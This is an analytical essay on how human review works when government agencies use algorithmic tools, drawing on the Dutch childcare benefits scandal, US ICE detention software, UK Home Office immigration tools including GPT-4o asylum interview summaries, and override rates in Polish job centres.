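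In aged care, an assessor interviews an older person about their needs, and a tool turns the answers into a result that affects how much support the person gets. Assessors reportedly could not override that result. If so, the assessor supplies information to the system but does not review its decision.

An assessor in that position might still influence the outcome by changing the answers. If she thought the tool would give a frail man too little help, she could slightly exaggerate his difficulties. That might get him the right support, but it would leave a false record and hide the tool's mistake from the people who could fix it. If assessors could formally override the tool and record their reasons, the department could at least see where they disagreed with its results.

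## What happened to human checking in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal?

The Dutch tax authority used a model to pick out risky claims for childcare benefit, and an official then checked them by hand. But the official didn't know why the model had picked a claim, and the rules could make a family repay everything over a missing signature. The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model rated parents without Dutch citizenship as riskier, but it probably caused less of the damage than people generally think.

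### From application to repayment

The Dutch state pays childcare benefit in advance and works out afterwards how much each family should have received. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), families on low incomes could get back up to 96% of their childcare costs, and families on high incomes 33.3%.

Imagine a mother on a low income whose childcare costs €12,500 a year. Her childcare benefit covers €12,000, and she pays the other €500. In December she reports a change in her childcare hours. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes what would have happened next. Software would have calculated her new benefit and drafted a decision. Once a month, the system turned all waiting drafts into formal decisions and prepared the payments,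 except for a few drafts it held back for examination.

From 2013, a risk classification model helped choose which applications and changes to hold back. It compared each one with past correct and incorrect examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and its childcare, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. Officials received the 100 cases with the highest scores. The benefits office also said that, in principle, its staff checked every case that scored above 0.8.

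If the mother's case was among them, an official looked through her details and usually asked for documents. Amnesty describes an immediate stop to payments, while Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says only that selection could delay them. If the official was satisfied, the office paid her, including any arrears. The head of the benefits office said the model was meant to catch mistakes before they grew into large year-end bills. That was a reasonable aim, and a family with its paperwork in order may have suffered nothing worse than a late payment.

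Now suppose the documents show that the mother paid only €400 of her €500 share. Under a proportionate rule, the authority might recognise €12,400 of costs, award her 96% of that and reclaim €96. But Amnesty International reports that an incomplete contribution was enough for the authority to reclaim the whole benefit, in her case €12,000. A high-income family with the same costs and the same €100 shortfall would have had to repay about €4,200, because it had received less.

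The official could also label a parent a fraudster, however small her mistake. If a parent with that label had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the authority automatically added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which barred her from repaying in instalments. Nobody verified the finding. The authority used the €3,000 threshold only to get through thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly. A simple threshold, with no AI involved, had entirely replaced human review of a decision that could lead to a family losing its home.

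### What the official knew

The tax authority confirmed in writing to the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that the official handling a case did not know why the system had selected it, and so could not check whether the reason was sound. If a family's score had risen because it travelled far to its childcare, the mother's work address might have explained the distance, but the official had no reason to look at it.

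Hiding the reasons a file was flagged has some merit, because an official who doesn't know them has to read the whole file and form her own view. If she saw "long distance to childcare", she might check only that. But an official who gets a file because a model ranked it among the riskiest already has grounds for suspicion. She may look for what is wrong with the file instead of asking whether anything is wrong, and then read a missing signature as a sign of fraud.

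It is unclear how much the score influenced officials in this way. To measure it, the office would have had to mix randomly chosen files in with the selected ones, without telling officials which were which.

The selection could do harm even if the score had no influence on officials. Suppose 10% of families in each of two groups of 10,000 have made the same small mistake. The office checks 800 families from the first group and 100 from the second. Impartial officials who find every mistake will make 80 families in the first group repay everything, and 10 in the second. Each decision follows the rules, so a supervisor who reopened the files would find nothing to correct. Yet families in the first group are eight times as likely to have to repay everything for the same mistake.

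An official reviewing the selected files can't see this problem, because she never sees the families who made the same mistake but weren't selected. Under Robodebt, more human checking of each debt could at least have exposed the false figures. In the Dutch system, officials could have examined every selected file carefully and still treated the two groups unequally.

### How nationality entered the process

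Nationality has some legitimate relevance to a claim, because a foreign parent needs the right to live in the Netherlands. For most people from outside the EU, that means having a residence permit. The model recorded only whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, not whether they had the right to live there, and it treated non-citizens as more likely to have made a mistake. The head of the benefits office said that not being a Dutch citizen could not by itself produce a high score.

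Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found the citizenship indicator in the model's records from March 2016 to October 2018, though the tax authority said it had been there since 2013. It concluded that this use of nationality was discriminatory, and also unlawful because the tax authority could have used less intrusive data. The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. That defence is weak, because separating Dutch citizens from everyone else is sorting people by nationality.

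The model may also have learned from earlier discrimination. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) calls this problem a "discriminatory loop" in a heading. In the example above, the office knows of 80 mistakes in the first group and 10 in the second, although both groups made 1,000. If it trains a model on all 20,000 files and counts the unchecked ones as correct, the first group will look eight times as risky. If it trains the model only on files that officials checked, the error rate will be 10% in both groups and the model will not learn a false difference between them. The size of any such loop therefore depended on which files the office used as examples of correct applications.

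The tax authority dropped the indicator in October 2018 because retraining showed that it no longer added predictive value, not because it was discriminatory. The authority attributed this to better public information and an improved application form, which had reduced mistakes. Alternatively, other indicators may have come to carry the same information, in which case removing this one would have changed little.

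### Fraud hunts run by people

The tax authority also searched for organised fraud, and people chose the targets of those searches. Some of the fraud was real. A criminal gang had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. Politicians had been pushing for tougher enforcement since 2011, and this case added to the pressure.

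In 2013 the authority set up a team called CAF to find people who organised such schemes. The team often looked into childcare providers, and it followed up tips from the police, health inspectors and other tax officials about problems such as incomplete contracts or childminders with too many children. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that the team sometimes looked up the model's scores for the parents involved, but did not use the model to choose its cases.

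Staff also looked up the parents' nationalities, on the theory that a shared background could point to organised abuse. In January 2014, the benefits office received a tip about false tax deductions for charitable gifts, involving 120 to 150 people and a single internet address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. The suspicion was that somebody was exploiting Ghanaians, not that Ghanaians were the organisers. The office nevertheless pulled the records of everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had claimed a benefit since the start of 2013, including 6,047 people who had applied for childcare benefit. The office's own analysis then found no clear link between abuse and nationality.

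Amnesty International says a tip led to an investigation of all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. The tax authority said it took no further action against them, but the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, could not confirm this.

The following month, two identity numbers from an old fraud case became active again. The office retrieved the records of all 363 Bulgarians who had applied for childcare benefit in the previous seven months, classed 246 of them as risky and decided to write to them.

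Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, gives odds ratios for people of foreign descent relative to everyone else. These allow a rough comparison between the model and the fraud team.

| What happened to the parent | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk model selected their case | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| The CAF team investigated them | 16.10 | n/a |
| The authority found intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |
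| The authority put them on its fraud blacklist | 5.25 | 3.90 |

An odds ratio of 8.39 would mean that the model selected about 78 in every 1,000 parents of foreign descent if it selected 10 in every 1,000 other parents. The gap for the fraud team was about twice as large. The figures don't show what caused either gap. The model's citizenship indicator did not count against Dutch citizens, and many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens, so other indicators must have contributed to the model's results.

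### Courts and ignored warnings

Parents who thought the authority had treated them too harshly could appeal, but for years the courts upheld the rule that a small mistake meant losing the whole benefit. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, abandoned that reading of the law only in October 2019. Until then, an official who wanted to ask for €96 instead of €12,000 would have gone against settled case law. The official had the authority to examine the file and could see that the mistake was trivial, but was not free to reach a proportionate result.

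Some people inside and outside the authority objected. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the benefits office, wrote an internal memo warning that the office had acted wrongly in one of the fraud team's cases and should compensate the parents. Her managers did not follow the advice, and Palmen, like Colleen Taylor in Australia, could identify the fault but not stop it. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the office's disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. Palmen's memo became public only in 2020. It shows that the office had been warned well before the scandal broke, though it doesn't explain how the harm began.

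Amnesty International reports that the authority also had to justify its new fraud detection methods by recovering enough money to pay for them, which gave it a financial reason to keep going. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer, so they couldn't send the document that might have cleared them.

Outside investigators did not always get accurate answers either. In July 2017 the tax authority told the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the head of the benefits office conceded that this had been incorrect or incomplete. Aleid Wolfsen, who chaired the regulator, said the tax authority had misled the regulator several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*.

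### How much to blame the algorithm

The objection to the model is that it made some families far more likely to come under scrutiny, partly because of their citizenship, and that those families couldn't find out. Parents couldn't challenge their scores because they had never heard of them, and officials didn't understand the scores, so they couldn't explain them. This helps explain which families suffered and why the pattern stayed hidden for so long.

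The model doesn't explain why a small mistake was so expensive for parents. If the authority had kept the model but reclaimed only what parents owed, the mother in the example would have faced an unfair check and a bill for €96. Many families would still have lost everything if it had scrapped the model but kept the recovery rule and the fraud team.

A rough calculation also suggests that the model can't account for most of the victims. If officials received 100 cases a month from the start of 2013 until October 2018, the model selected about 7,000. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward. Even if every selection had led to a wrongful demand, those cases would make up only a sixth of the total. The estimate is uncertain because officials may have checked more than 100 cases in some months, and some of the parents who came forward may not have been victims. But Amnesty International,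 the model's best-known critic, also calls it "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal.

The law, the courts and the officials who enforced the rules therefore better explain how much families lost, while the model and the fraud team better explain why so many of those families had foreign roots. A fairer model would have spread the harm more evenly, but each repayment demand would have been just as ruinous.

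### Inquiries, fines and compensation

A parliamentary committee reported in *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020 that for years parents had stood no chance of proving their innocence. The cabinet resigned the following month. It also admitted that the authority had been more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or second nationality. In February 2024 a second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind to People and the Law*, held parliament, the government and the courts responsible.

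The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, as Computable reported. The responsible minister recalled accepting the findings behind the fine in a letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021). A further fine of €3.7 million followed in 2022 over the fraud blacklist.

The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. By June 2021 it had paid 19,000 of the 42,000 who had come forward and was also compensating about 70,000 children. But the procedure was so complicated that some parents faced years of waiting, and the government was still processing claims in 2025. In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

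### Britain's test on Universal Credit

The Department for Work and Pensions is testing an AI model that helps choose which claims for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, its staff should review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported the test in November. The claims go into an existing programme, Targeted Case Review, which checks whether claimants are getting the right amount. According to Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, these checks can uncover underpayments as well as overpayments and fraud.

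The department's main safeguard is that staff will make all the decisions. Critics worry about bias, secrecy and stress for claimants, and researchers have warned that the model could disadvantage some groups. The Dutch case suggests that the safeguard doesn't fully address these concerns, because fair decisions on the reviewed claims can't make up for an unfair choice of whom to review.

In October an MP asked the government how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, and how the results differed between groups protected by equality law. The government replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures. The answer is compatible with the test, since a case review isn't a fraud investigation, but it gives very little information about a model that selects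 people for reviews that may uncover fraud. The Dutch tax authority drew a similar distinction, describing its model as a tool for supervision and avoiding the word "fraud".

The same answer lists the reviews among measures to save £14.6 billion from fraud, error and debt by 2030–31. This target gives managers a reason to value a model more for finding overpayments than for finding underpayments, though it doesn't show that the department will treat claimants unfairly.

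The department made more detailed promises about its machine learning at an earlier hearing, described in The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. Officials said that the models would only guide decisions, that analysts from outside the teams running them would oversee checks for bias, and that the department would publish results with its annual accounts. They warned that publishing too much could help fraudsters. According to Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy*, the department admitted to MPs that its fraud detection AI was biased, but said the system was still at an early stage of learning.

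The worry about helping fraudsters is a fair reason to keep a model's indicators secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold figures on how often the model selects people from each group and how many of those reviews find a mistake. The department would also need to review some claims at random to tell whether people the model doesn't select make the same mistakes.

A review can harm a claimant even if the final decision is right. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol with a history of suicidal thoughts. Her first review lasted from August 2024 to July 2025. The Department for Work and Pensions began another less than three months later, although it is supposed to wait at least six. It apologised, restarted that review in March 2026 despite a letter from her doctor,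 and opened another in November. An independent examiner upheld two of her complaints, and the department has now promised not to review her again. There is no indication that AI selected her claim, but a person or a system chose it for each review, and being chosen caused much of the harm to her.

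## What happens when immigration software favours one answer?

Software that favours one answer can change decisions even when officials keep the power to disagree. In 2017 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) stopped its detention software from recommending release, and the share of people it released fell by about half. The British Home Office's enforcement software also makes agreeing with it easier than disagreeing, but the effect is unknown because no figures on how often officials agree appear to be public.

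### A tool that could no longer recommend release

When ICE arrests someone it may deport, an officer must decide whether to detain that person while the case continues. Since 2012, a program called the Risk Classification Assessment has advised officers on this decision. ICE detains more than 350,000 people a year, according to *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020).

The tool rates a person's danger to the public and risk of absconding as low, medium or high. The Intercept (2020) reported that the tool could originally recommend detention, detention with the possibility of release on bond (money the person forfeits by failing to appear), or outright release, or leave the decision to a supervisor. Officers and their supervisors then affirmed or overrode the recommendation.

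NYCLU (2020), a data analysis that the New York Civil Liberties Union filed in court, found that the tool stopped recommending bond in about February 2015 and release in about June 2017. ICE said it had removed the release recommendation to align its processes with President Trump's executive order on immigration enforcement, according to Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018). A statement in Vice said the tool could still advise on bond, which is hard to reconcile with the court analysis.

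After the change, the software could no longer recommend release, even for someone it rated low on both risks. It could recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor. ICE also cut referrals by two thirds, so the software recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

### What officers did next

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares decisions made just before and just after the software changed on 5 June 2017. It uses a regression discontinuity in time, which estimates the trend in releases on each side of that date and measures the jump between them. If the people ICE arrested just before the change were similar to those it arrested just after, and nothing else altered officers' behaviour at that moment, the jump is the effect of the new software.

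Releases, with or without bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's recommendation.

Officers overrode the software slightly more often after the change, but not often enough to offset it. An example with invented numbers, chosen to fit the pattern Hausman found, shows why. It compares 1,000 people arrested before the change with 1,000 similar people arrested after it.

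| Software's answer | People before | Released before | People after | Released after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Refer to a supervisor | 270 | 54 | 90 | 18 |
| Detain | 630 | 6 | 910 | 32 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 50 |

Officers in this example release fewer people after the change, even though the share of detention recommendations they override rises from 1% to 3.5%. The software now also recommends detention for some people it would previously have recommended for release or sent to a supervisor. To release as many people as before, officers would have had to override 82 of the 910 recommendations, or 9%. A manager who looked only at the override rate could wrongly conclude that officers had become more independent.

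Hausman found that while the tool could still recommend release, officers overrode those recommendations well over half the time. They almost never overrode recommendations to detain. By contrast, in one study Hausman cites, judges in criminal cases overrode 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of those to detain.

The default pushed officials the way they already leaned. The change affected only about five decisions in every hundred, but those five were half of all the releases ICE had been granting.

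### Orders from above

Politics is the obvious alternative explanation for the decline in releases in 2017. Trump issued his executive order in January, and officers had already begun to depart from release recommendations in February, four months before ICE changed the software. Some of that year's decline was therefore unrelated to the tool's new menu.

Hausman's design deals with much of this problem, because a gradual hardening would show up in the trend before 5 June as well as after it. But it can't separate the software's effect from that of an instruction that reached officers in the same week, including any explanation ICE gave them of the new software and the reasons for it. I think the software probably mattered, because the drop was so sudden, but the estimate may include some effect of whatever managers said about it.

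ICE also cut referrals and altered the flight-risk scores when it removed the release recommendation, and Hausman couldn't measure how much each change contributed. Some officers may have detained people because the software now rated them as more likely to abscond. Kentucky's bail reform gives better evidence on this point because the state didn't change its risk scores when it added a recommendation.

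Even a perfect estimate would not show why officers followed the tool's recommendations. They may have trusted the tool or wanted to save effort. They may also have read the missing option as an order, and supervisors' behaviour suggests they would have had reason to. Hausman notes that ICE officers answer to their superiors and lack the independence of judges, which might have given the tool's recommendations more weight.

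If officers were obeying their managers rather than trusting the software, the case is weak evidence of automation bias. It is still relevant to default-on mandates because those also come from superiors. A department that makes one answer the norm and overturns the decisions of staff who choose another leaves them little practical discretion, whatever they think of the software.

An elected government is entitled to detain more people within the law, and changing the software is an efficient way to carry out that policy. But the tool kept producing what looked like an individual risk assessment after ICE had ruled out one of the possible results. Hausman suggests that agencies make such changes as openly as any other policy change. The study measured releases, so it doesn't show how many of the additional people in detention would have absconded or harmed anyone.

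### New York and the inspector's figures

In 2020 lawyers sued ICE, arguing that its New York field office had stopped making individual decisions and was refusing release to almost everyone. The lawsuit, as quoted by The Intercept, argued that releases should have increased after 2017 because more of the people arrested qualified for them. This would count against the explanation that ICE was refusing release more often because it was arresting more dangerous people.

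The parties' March 2022 settlement required ICE to decide each case individually. Three years later, lawyers from NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, filed a motion accusing ICE of breaching the settlement. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, they said the New York office had released one person and offered nobody bond between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8%. Most of that period was under Biden, so the allegation extends beyond the Trump administration, which removed the release recommendation.

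One release at that rate implies a group of about 500 people. The figure comes from one side of a lawsuit, and it would be less significant if the law required ICE to detain many of these people. But if officers had real discretion over most of the 500, it is hard to believe that careful individual review would have found only one person suitable for release.

National figures are a little less extreme. HSToday reports that an inspection by the department's Inspector General found that ICE released about 3% of the people the tool recommended detaining in the 2022 and 2023 financial years (11,754 of 339,478). Nearly all of those released (11,608) had a high flight-risk rating, while only 328 had a high rating for danger to the public. This suggests that the most contested part of the tool is its prediction of who will abscond.

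The inspectors sampled 266 of the releases and found that officers and supervisors had failed to justify 190 of them adequately. Their criticism was fair, because an officer who releases someone with a high risk rating should be able to explain why. But the sample contained only disagreements, so it gives no information about the other 327,724 people. It would leave out an officer who detained somebody without reading the file, but an officer who read the file carefully, released the person and wrote too short a note would count as a failure.

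The inspectors blamed poor oversight. ICE had assigned an office to oversee the risk assessments, but that office disbanded in January 2017 and ICE never reassigned the work. By that account, nobody was responsible for oversight five months later, when ICE removed the recommendation to release.

### Reasons for rejecting, none for accepting

The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool, or IPIC, makes accepting its recommendations less work than rejecting them. It searches the department's records and recommends people for particular decisions or enforcement action. It uses fixed "business rules", so, like Robodebt, it need not involve machine learning. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) still lists it among the tools the Home Office is testing or using.

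The software's recommendations can concern detention, removal from the country, voluntary departure, denial of services or referral to another government department. The training materials also mention bail conditions and applications under the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets European citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit stay there. A mistake in some of these decisions could lead to the removal of someone with a right to remain.

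Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* says that the official handling a case has to explain a decision to reject the software's recommendation, but not a decision to accept it. The official also has longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

Suppose IPIC recommends a man for removal because his record shows that his visa has expired, and the caseworker accepts. She later finds a letter showing that he applied for an extension before the expiry date. If the period for changing an acceptance has closed, she can't correct her answer in the tool and has to find another way to stop the process. If she had wrongly rejected the recommendation, she would have had longer to reconsider and approve his removal.

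The shorter period applies to the mistake that does the man more harm, though the designers may have had a practical reason for the difference. An accepted recommendation may lead to other work, such as a letter or a visit, and colleagues need to know that the decision is settled. A rejected one leaves the case where it was, so reopening it disrupts nothing.

Wrong records make this worse. Privacy International says the Home Office has already listed thousands of people with incorrect names, photographs or immigration statuses. A caseworker who checks IPIC's recommendation only against the same faulty record will find that the two agree.

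Privacy International is a campaign group that opposes these tools, but its account of the screens rests on Home Office documents, including reference manuals for caseworkers and managers, which it attached to its *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*. The manuals are good evidence of what the software allows but weak evidence of how staff use it, since a conscientious team might examine every recommendation despite the design.

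The Home Office has said little in public about how officials use IPIC. It released information only after a year of requests and a complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, and it refused to describe the recommendations in detail because migrants might "game" the system. But migrants can't learn how to avoid a detention recommendation just from knowing that IPIC can make one. The Home Office appears to train staff in their duties under equality and data protection law. According to a request quoted in an ICO ruling, the department's equality assessment mentions such training.

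The duty to explain could also improve some decisions. The crowdworkers who had to type in corrections made fewer mistaken objections as well as fewer sound ones. Hausman cites a similar finding from Mummolo's study of New York's police. When the department required more paperwork for each street stop, officers made fewer stops, and a larger share of their searches found contraband. Writing out the reasons seems to have discouraged stops that officers could not easily justify.

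In New York, police officers had to complete paperwork when they wanted to intervene in somebody's life, whereas under IPIC, officials have to complete it when they decline to intervene. Under a rule modelled on the police example, caseworkers would have to justify accepting a recommendation to detain or remove someone, and might be able to reject one with a click.

IPIC can also filter cases by nationality, which Privacy International considers potentially discriminatory. In 2020, under threat of litigation, the Home Office withdrew a "streaming" algorithm that sorted visa applications and treated some nationalities differently from others. That case is more relevant to unequal selection, the problem in the Dutch benefits office, than to whether officials check software's output.

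### Ankle tags and automatic scores

The Home Office can require someone on immigration bail to wear a GPS ankle tag, and it reviews every three months whether the tracking is still appropriate. Its Electronic Monitoring Review Tool helps with these reviews, according to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*.

The tool can generate a "harm score", which sets the minimum time a person must wear the tag before switching to a device that isn't fitted to the body. It can also recommend at each review whether the person should stay on the tag or switch. The reviewer can only accept or reject that recommendation.

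A reviewer who thinks a woman should carry no device therefore has no suitable option. If the tool recommends keeping the ankle tag, rejecting that typically means moving her to the other device, which also tracks her around the clock. And if the harm score fixes how long she must spend on each device, a sympathetic reviewer may be able to do little about the total time.

The information that reaches the reviewer may also include a judgement that no person has made. Privacy International says that an unpublished policy seems to treat any period when a tag is out of contact as a breach of bail conditions. If the battery in the woman's tag fails overnight, the tool counts the gap as a breach and recommends that she stay on the tag, and the reviewer sees someone with a poor record of compliance. To discover the mistake, the reviewer would have to ask why the tag lost contact, which is the sort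 of enquiry that Robodebt cut out.

Privacy International argues that the harm score amounts to a decision made without human involvement. Whether it does depends on the legal test for solely automated decisions. The Home Office treated the tagging tool as an extension of IPIC and did not assess its data protection risks separately, reasoning that the two worked similarly. This is unconvincing because IPIC selects people for many kinds of action, while the tagging tool calculates how long someone must remain under surveillance.

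### The missing acceptance rates

In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about both tools. It asked the regulator to order the Home Office to stop using them, or at least to bring them within the law. Its case page, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, gives no outcome. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* reported in June 2026 that critics were threatening the ICO with legal action for allegedly ignoring thousands of complaints, so a long silence doesn't imply that the regulator finds this one weak.

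According to the complaint, the design of the two tools encourages officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. That is a sensible prediction, but testing it requires acceptance rates, which do not appear to be public for either tool. If officials rejected 40% of IPIC's recommendations despite having to explain each rejection, the design would look much less important than if they rejected 1%. It would be more useful to compare rates before and after the Home Office introduced the duty to explain, or between teams with and without that duty.

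ICE has not been especially open, but the United States has disclosed more about how its immigration software is used than Britain has. Freedom-of-information requests in the United States produced records of individual detention decisions, including dates, risk ratings and recommendations. Requests in Britain produced mainly manuals and policy documents. Researchers can therefore measure how the American software changed decisions, but can only describe the British software's intended use.

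### AI summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office also uses generative AI on asylum claims. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises the transcripts of claimants' interviews, and Asylum Policy Search answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in other countries. Both run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Neither recommends granting or refusing a claim, so they don't favour an answer as openly as the detention software did, but a summary can still bias a decision by omitting parts of the interview.

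The Electronic Immigration Network reports that in the Home Office's pilot, summaries saved an average of 23 minutes per case and the policy tool saved 37. A review of outcomes found no apparent effect on the quality of decisions. But the summaries did not cite the transcript, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search for the passage herself. Computing reports that 23% of the caseworkers who tested the summaries were not fully confident in them.

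About 9% of the pilot's summaries were inaccurate or incomplete, and the Home Office removed them from the trial. This was fair to the claimants, but if caseworkers never saw the bad summaries, the finding about decision quality applies only to summaries that had already passed inspection. It doesn't show whether a caseworker would notice a bad one, which is what matters most now that the tool is in general use.

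That began in April 2026, and the results of the first checks afterwards were worse. Experts in the department examined 203 summaries between April and July. According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, 22% failed a first assessment, and 30 of the 56 examined at a second stage also failed.

The failure rate depends on which summaries the second stage examined. If it rechecked those that had failed or looked doubtful at the first stage, the 30 may be the confirmed failures, about 15% of the sample. If it examined only those that had passed, the failures add up to about 75, or 37%. Open Rights Group, the digital rights organisation that obtained the figures, says the procedure for failing a summary was unclear. The experts may also have used a stricter standard than the one used in the pilot, so the tool hasn't necessarily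 become less accurate.

Even 15% would be a serious problem at this scale. Open Rights Group estimates that the Home Office processed 70,000 cases in those four months. The experts checked only about 0.3% of the summaries, but if their sample was representative, roughly 10,000 were unfit for use. The policy tool has no comparable quality check, and Anna Turley, the minister responsible, confirmed in August that testing of it had ended.

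Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* says that the Home Office uses the tools in every asylum decision. If so, using AI is now standard practice in this work, whether or not a written rule requires it. The Home Office confirmed that it had not followed the AI Playbook, the government's guidance to departments on using AI safely. It cited the pilots in its explanation, but Open Rights Group points out that the guidance came out before either tool's full launch.

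The promised speed is hard to see in the overall figures. Open Rights Group calculates that monthly first decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, while the average wait between interview and decision rose by 29%. Staffing, policy or the mix of claims could easily explain these changes, so they aren't evidence that the summaries slow decisions. Saving 23 minutes per case may also make little difference to the wait if most of it has other causes.

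### Whether anyone still reads the transcript

A bad summary does little harm if the caseworker also reads the interview. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, describes the summary as the document "the decision maker actually reads". The Home Office told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information (reported in Bot Mutiny, *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports*, 2026). It also said that staff cannot use the tools "in isolation".

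These accounts could be compatible. A caseworker who reads the summary and looks up two passages in the transcript hasn't used the tool in isolation, but hasn't read the full interview either. The Home Office's statement doesn't say that caseworkers must read the whole transcript, and there seems to be no public evidence of how many do.

The time saving is ambiguous evidence of how much caseworkers still read. Computing mentions a potential 30% reduction in the time spent summarising interviews. If that is the same saving as the 23 minutes, the task used to take about 77 minutes and now takes about 54. Caseworkers might have stopped writing their own summaries but still be reading every page, which would be a fairly harmless use of AI. Or they might be reading less, which would remove the main protection against its mistakes.

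Writing a summary may have been part of the review. A caseworker who has to set out a claimant's story in order is likely to notice when a date doesn't fit or when she has misunderstood who made a threat. If software gives her a fluent summary to start from, she may read the transcript to confirm it, and a missing fact is hard to notice because nothing in the summary points to it.

Suppose a man tells his interviewer that the police came to his brother's house and asked for him by name. The interview summary mentions only the visit, leaving out the detail he needed to show that he was in danger. The caseworker concludes that nobody was looking for him in particular and refuses the claim. An omission could also help a claimant, for instance if the summary left out a contradiction in his story.

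He can't easily catch the mistake himself. Claimants may correct their interview record, but Illingworth says they aren't allowed to see the summary, and Open Rights Group found that the Home Office doesn't tell them when it has used AI to make one. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who monitors the Home Office's immigration work, could investigate. The inspector found last year that the effectiveness and reliability of one of the tools "were varied", and has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections.

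## How often do officials overrule the system, and are they right to?

Officials overrule the software that advises them at very different rates. Staff in Polish job centres changed fewer than 4% of the profiles that a program suggested for unemployed people, while bail judges in one American city rejected 54% of an algorithm's recommendations to keep someone in jail. These rates don't show whether the officials were right. About nine in ten of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, and the Polish staff were mostly accepting the output of a badly designed program.

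### What an override rate can hide

The *override rate* is the share of a system's recommendations that officials change or reject. It depends on how often the system is wrong (*p*), what share of its wrong recommendations officials overrule (*d*), and what share of its right ones they overrule (*f*):

override rate = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Very different offices can therefore have the same override rate. Each of the hypothetical offices below handles 1,000 recommendations to grant or refuse a claim and overrules 40 of them.

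| Office | Wrong recommendations | Errors staff corrected | Errors staff introduced | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software, careful staff | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate software, staff who usually overrule the wrong cases | 40 | 4 | 36 | 72 |
| Poor software, staff who overrule at random | 400 | 16 | 24 | 408 |

When the choice is simply yes or no, overruling the software reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. If the software errs in a proportion *p* of cases, staff must be more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to overrule a wrong recommendation as a right one. This threshold rises as the software improves, so officials need better judgement to justify overruling it. The threshold is four if the software errs in 20% of cases and 19 if it errs in 5%. The sceptical reviewer in the earlier example, whose ratio was seven, would improve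 on the first system but not the second.

Researchers can find out which recommendations were wrong by adding known mistakes, called seeded errors, to real cases or by studying an accidental fault in the system. They can also look at what happened to people afterwards, but the decision often makes this impossible. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, for example, researchers can't observe what the defendant would have done if released.

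### Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, job centres in Poland used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, such as training and subsidised jobs, while people in profile III could get almost none. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* reports that the program scored 24 pieces of information about each person and that 33% of unemployed people ended up in profile III. Staff had the final say, but they had to explain their decision only if they changed the profile.

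Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Marianna Zieleńska (2022) found that staff changed fewer than 4% of the profiles. This low rate would be reassuring only if the program had been accurate, and Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) concluded in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that it failed basic methodological standards. Its data on unemployed people were unreliable, and its designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions.

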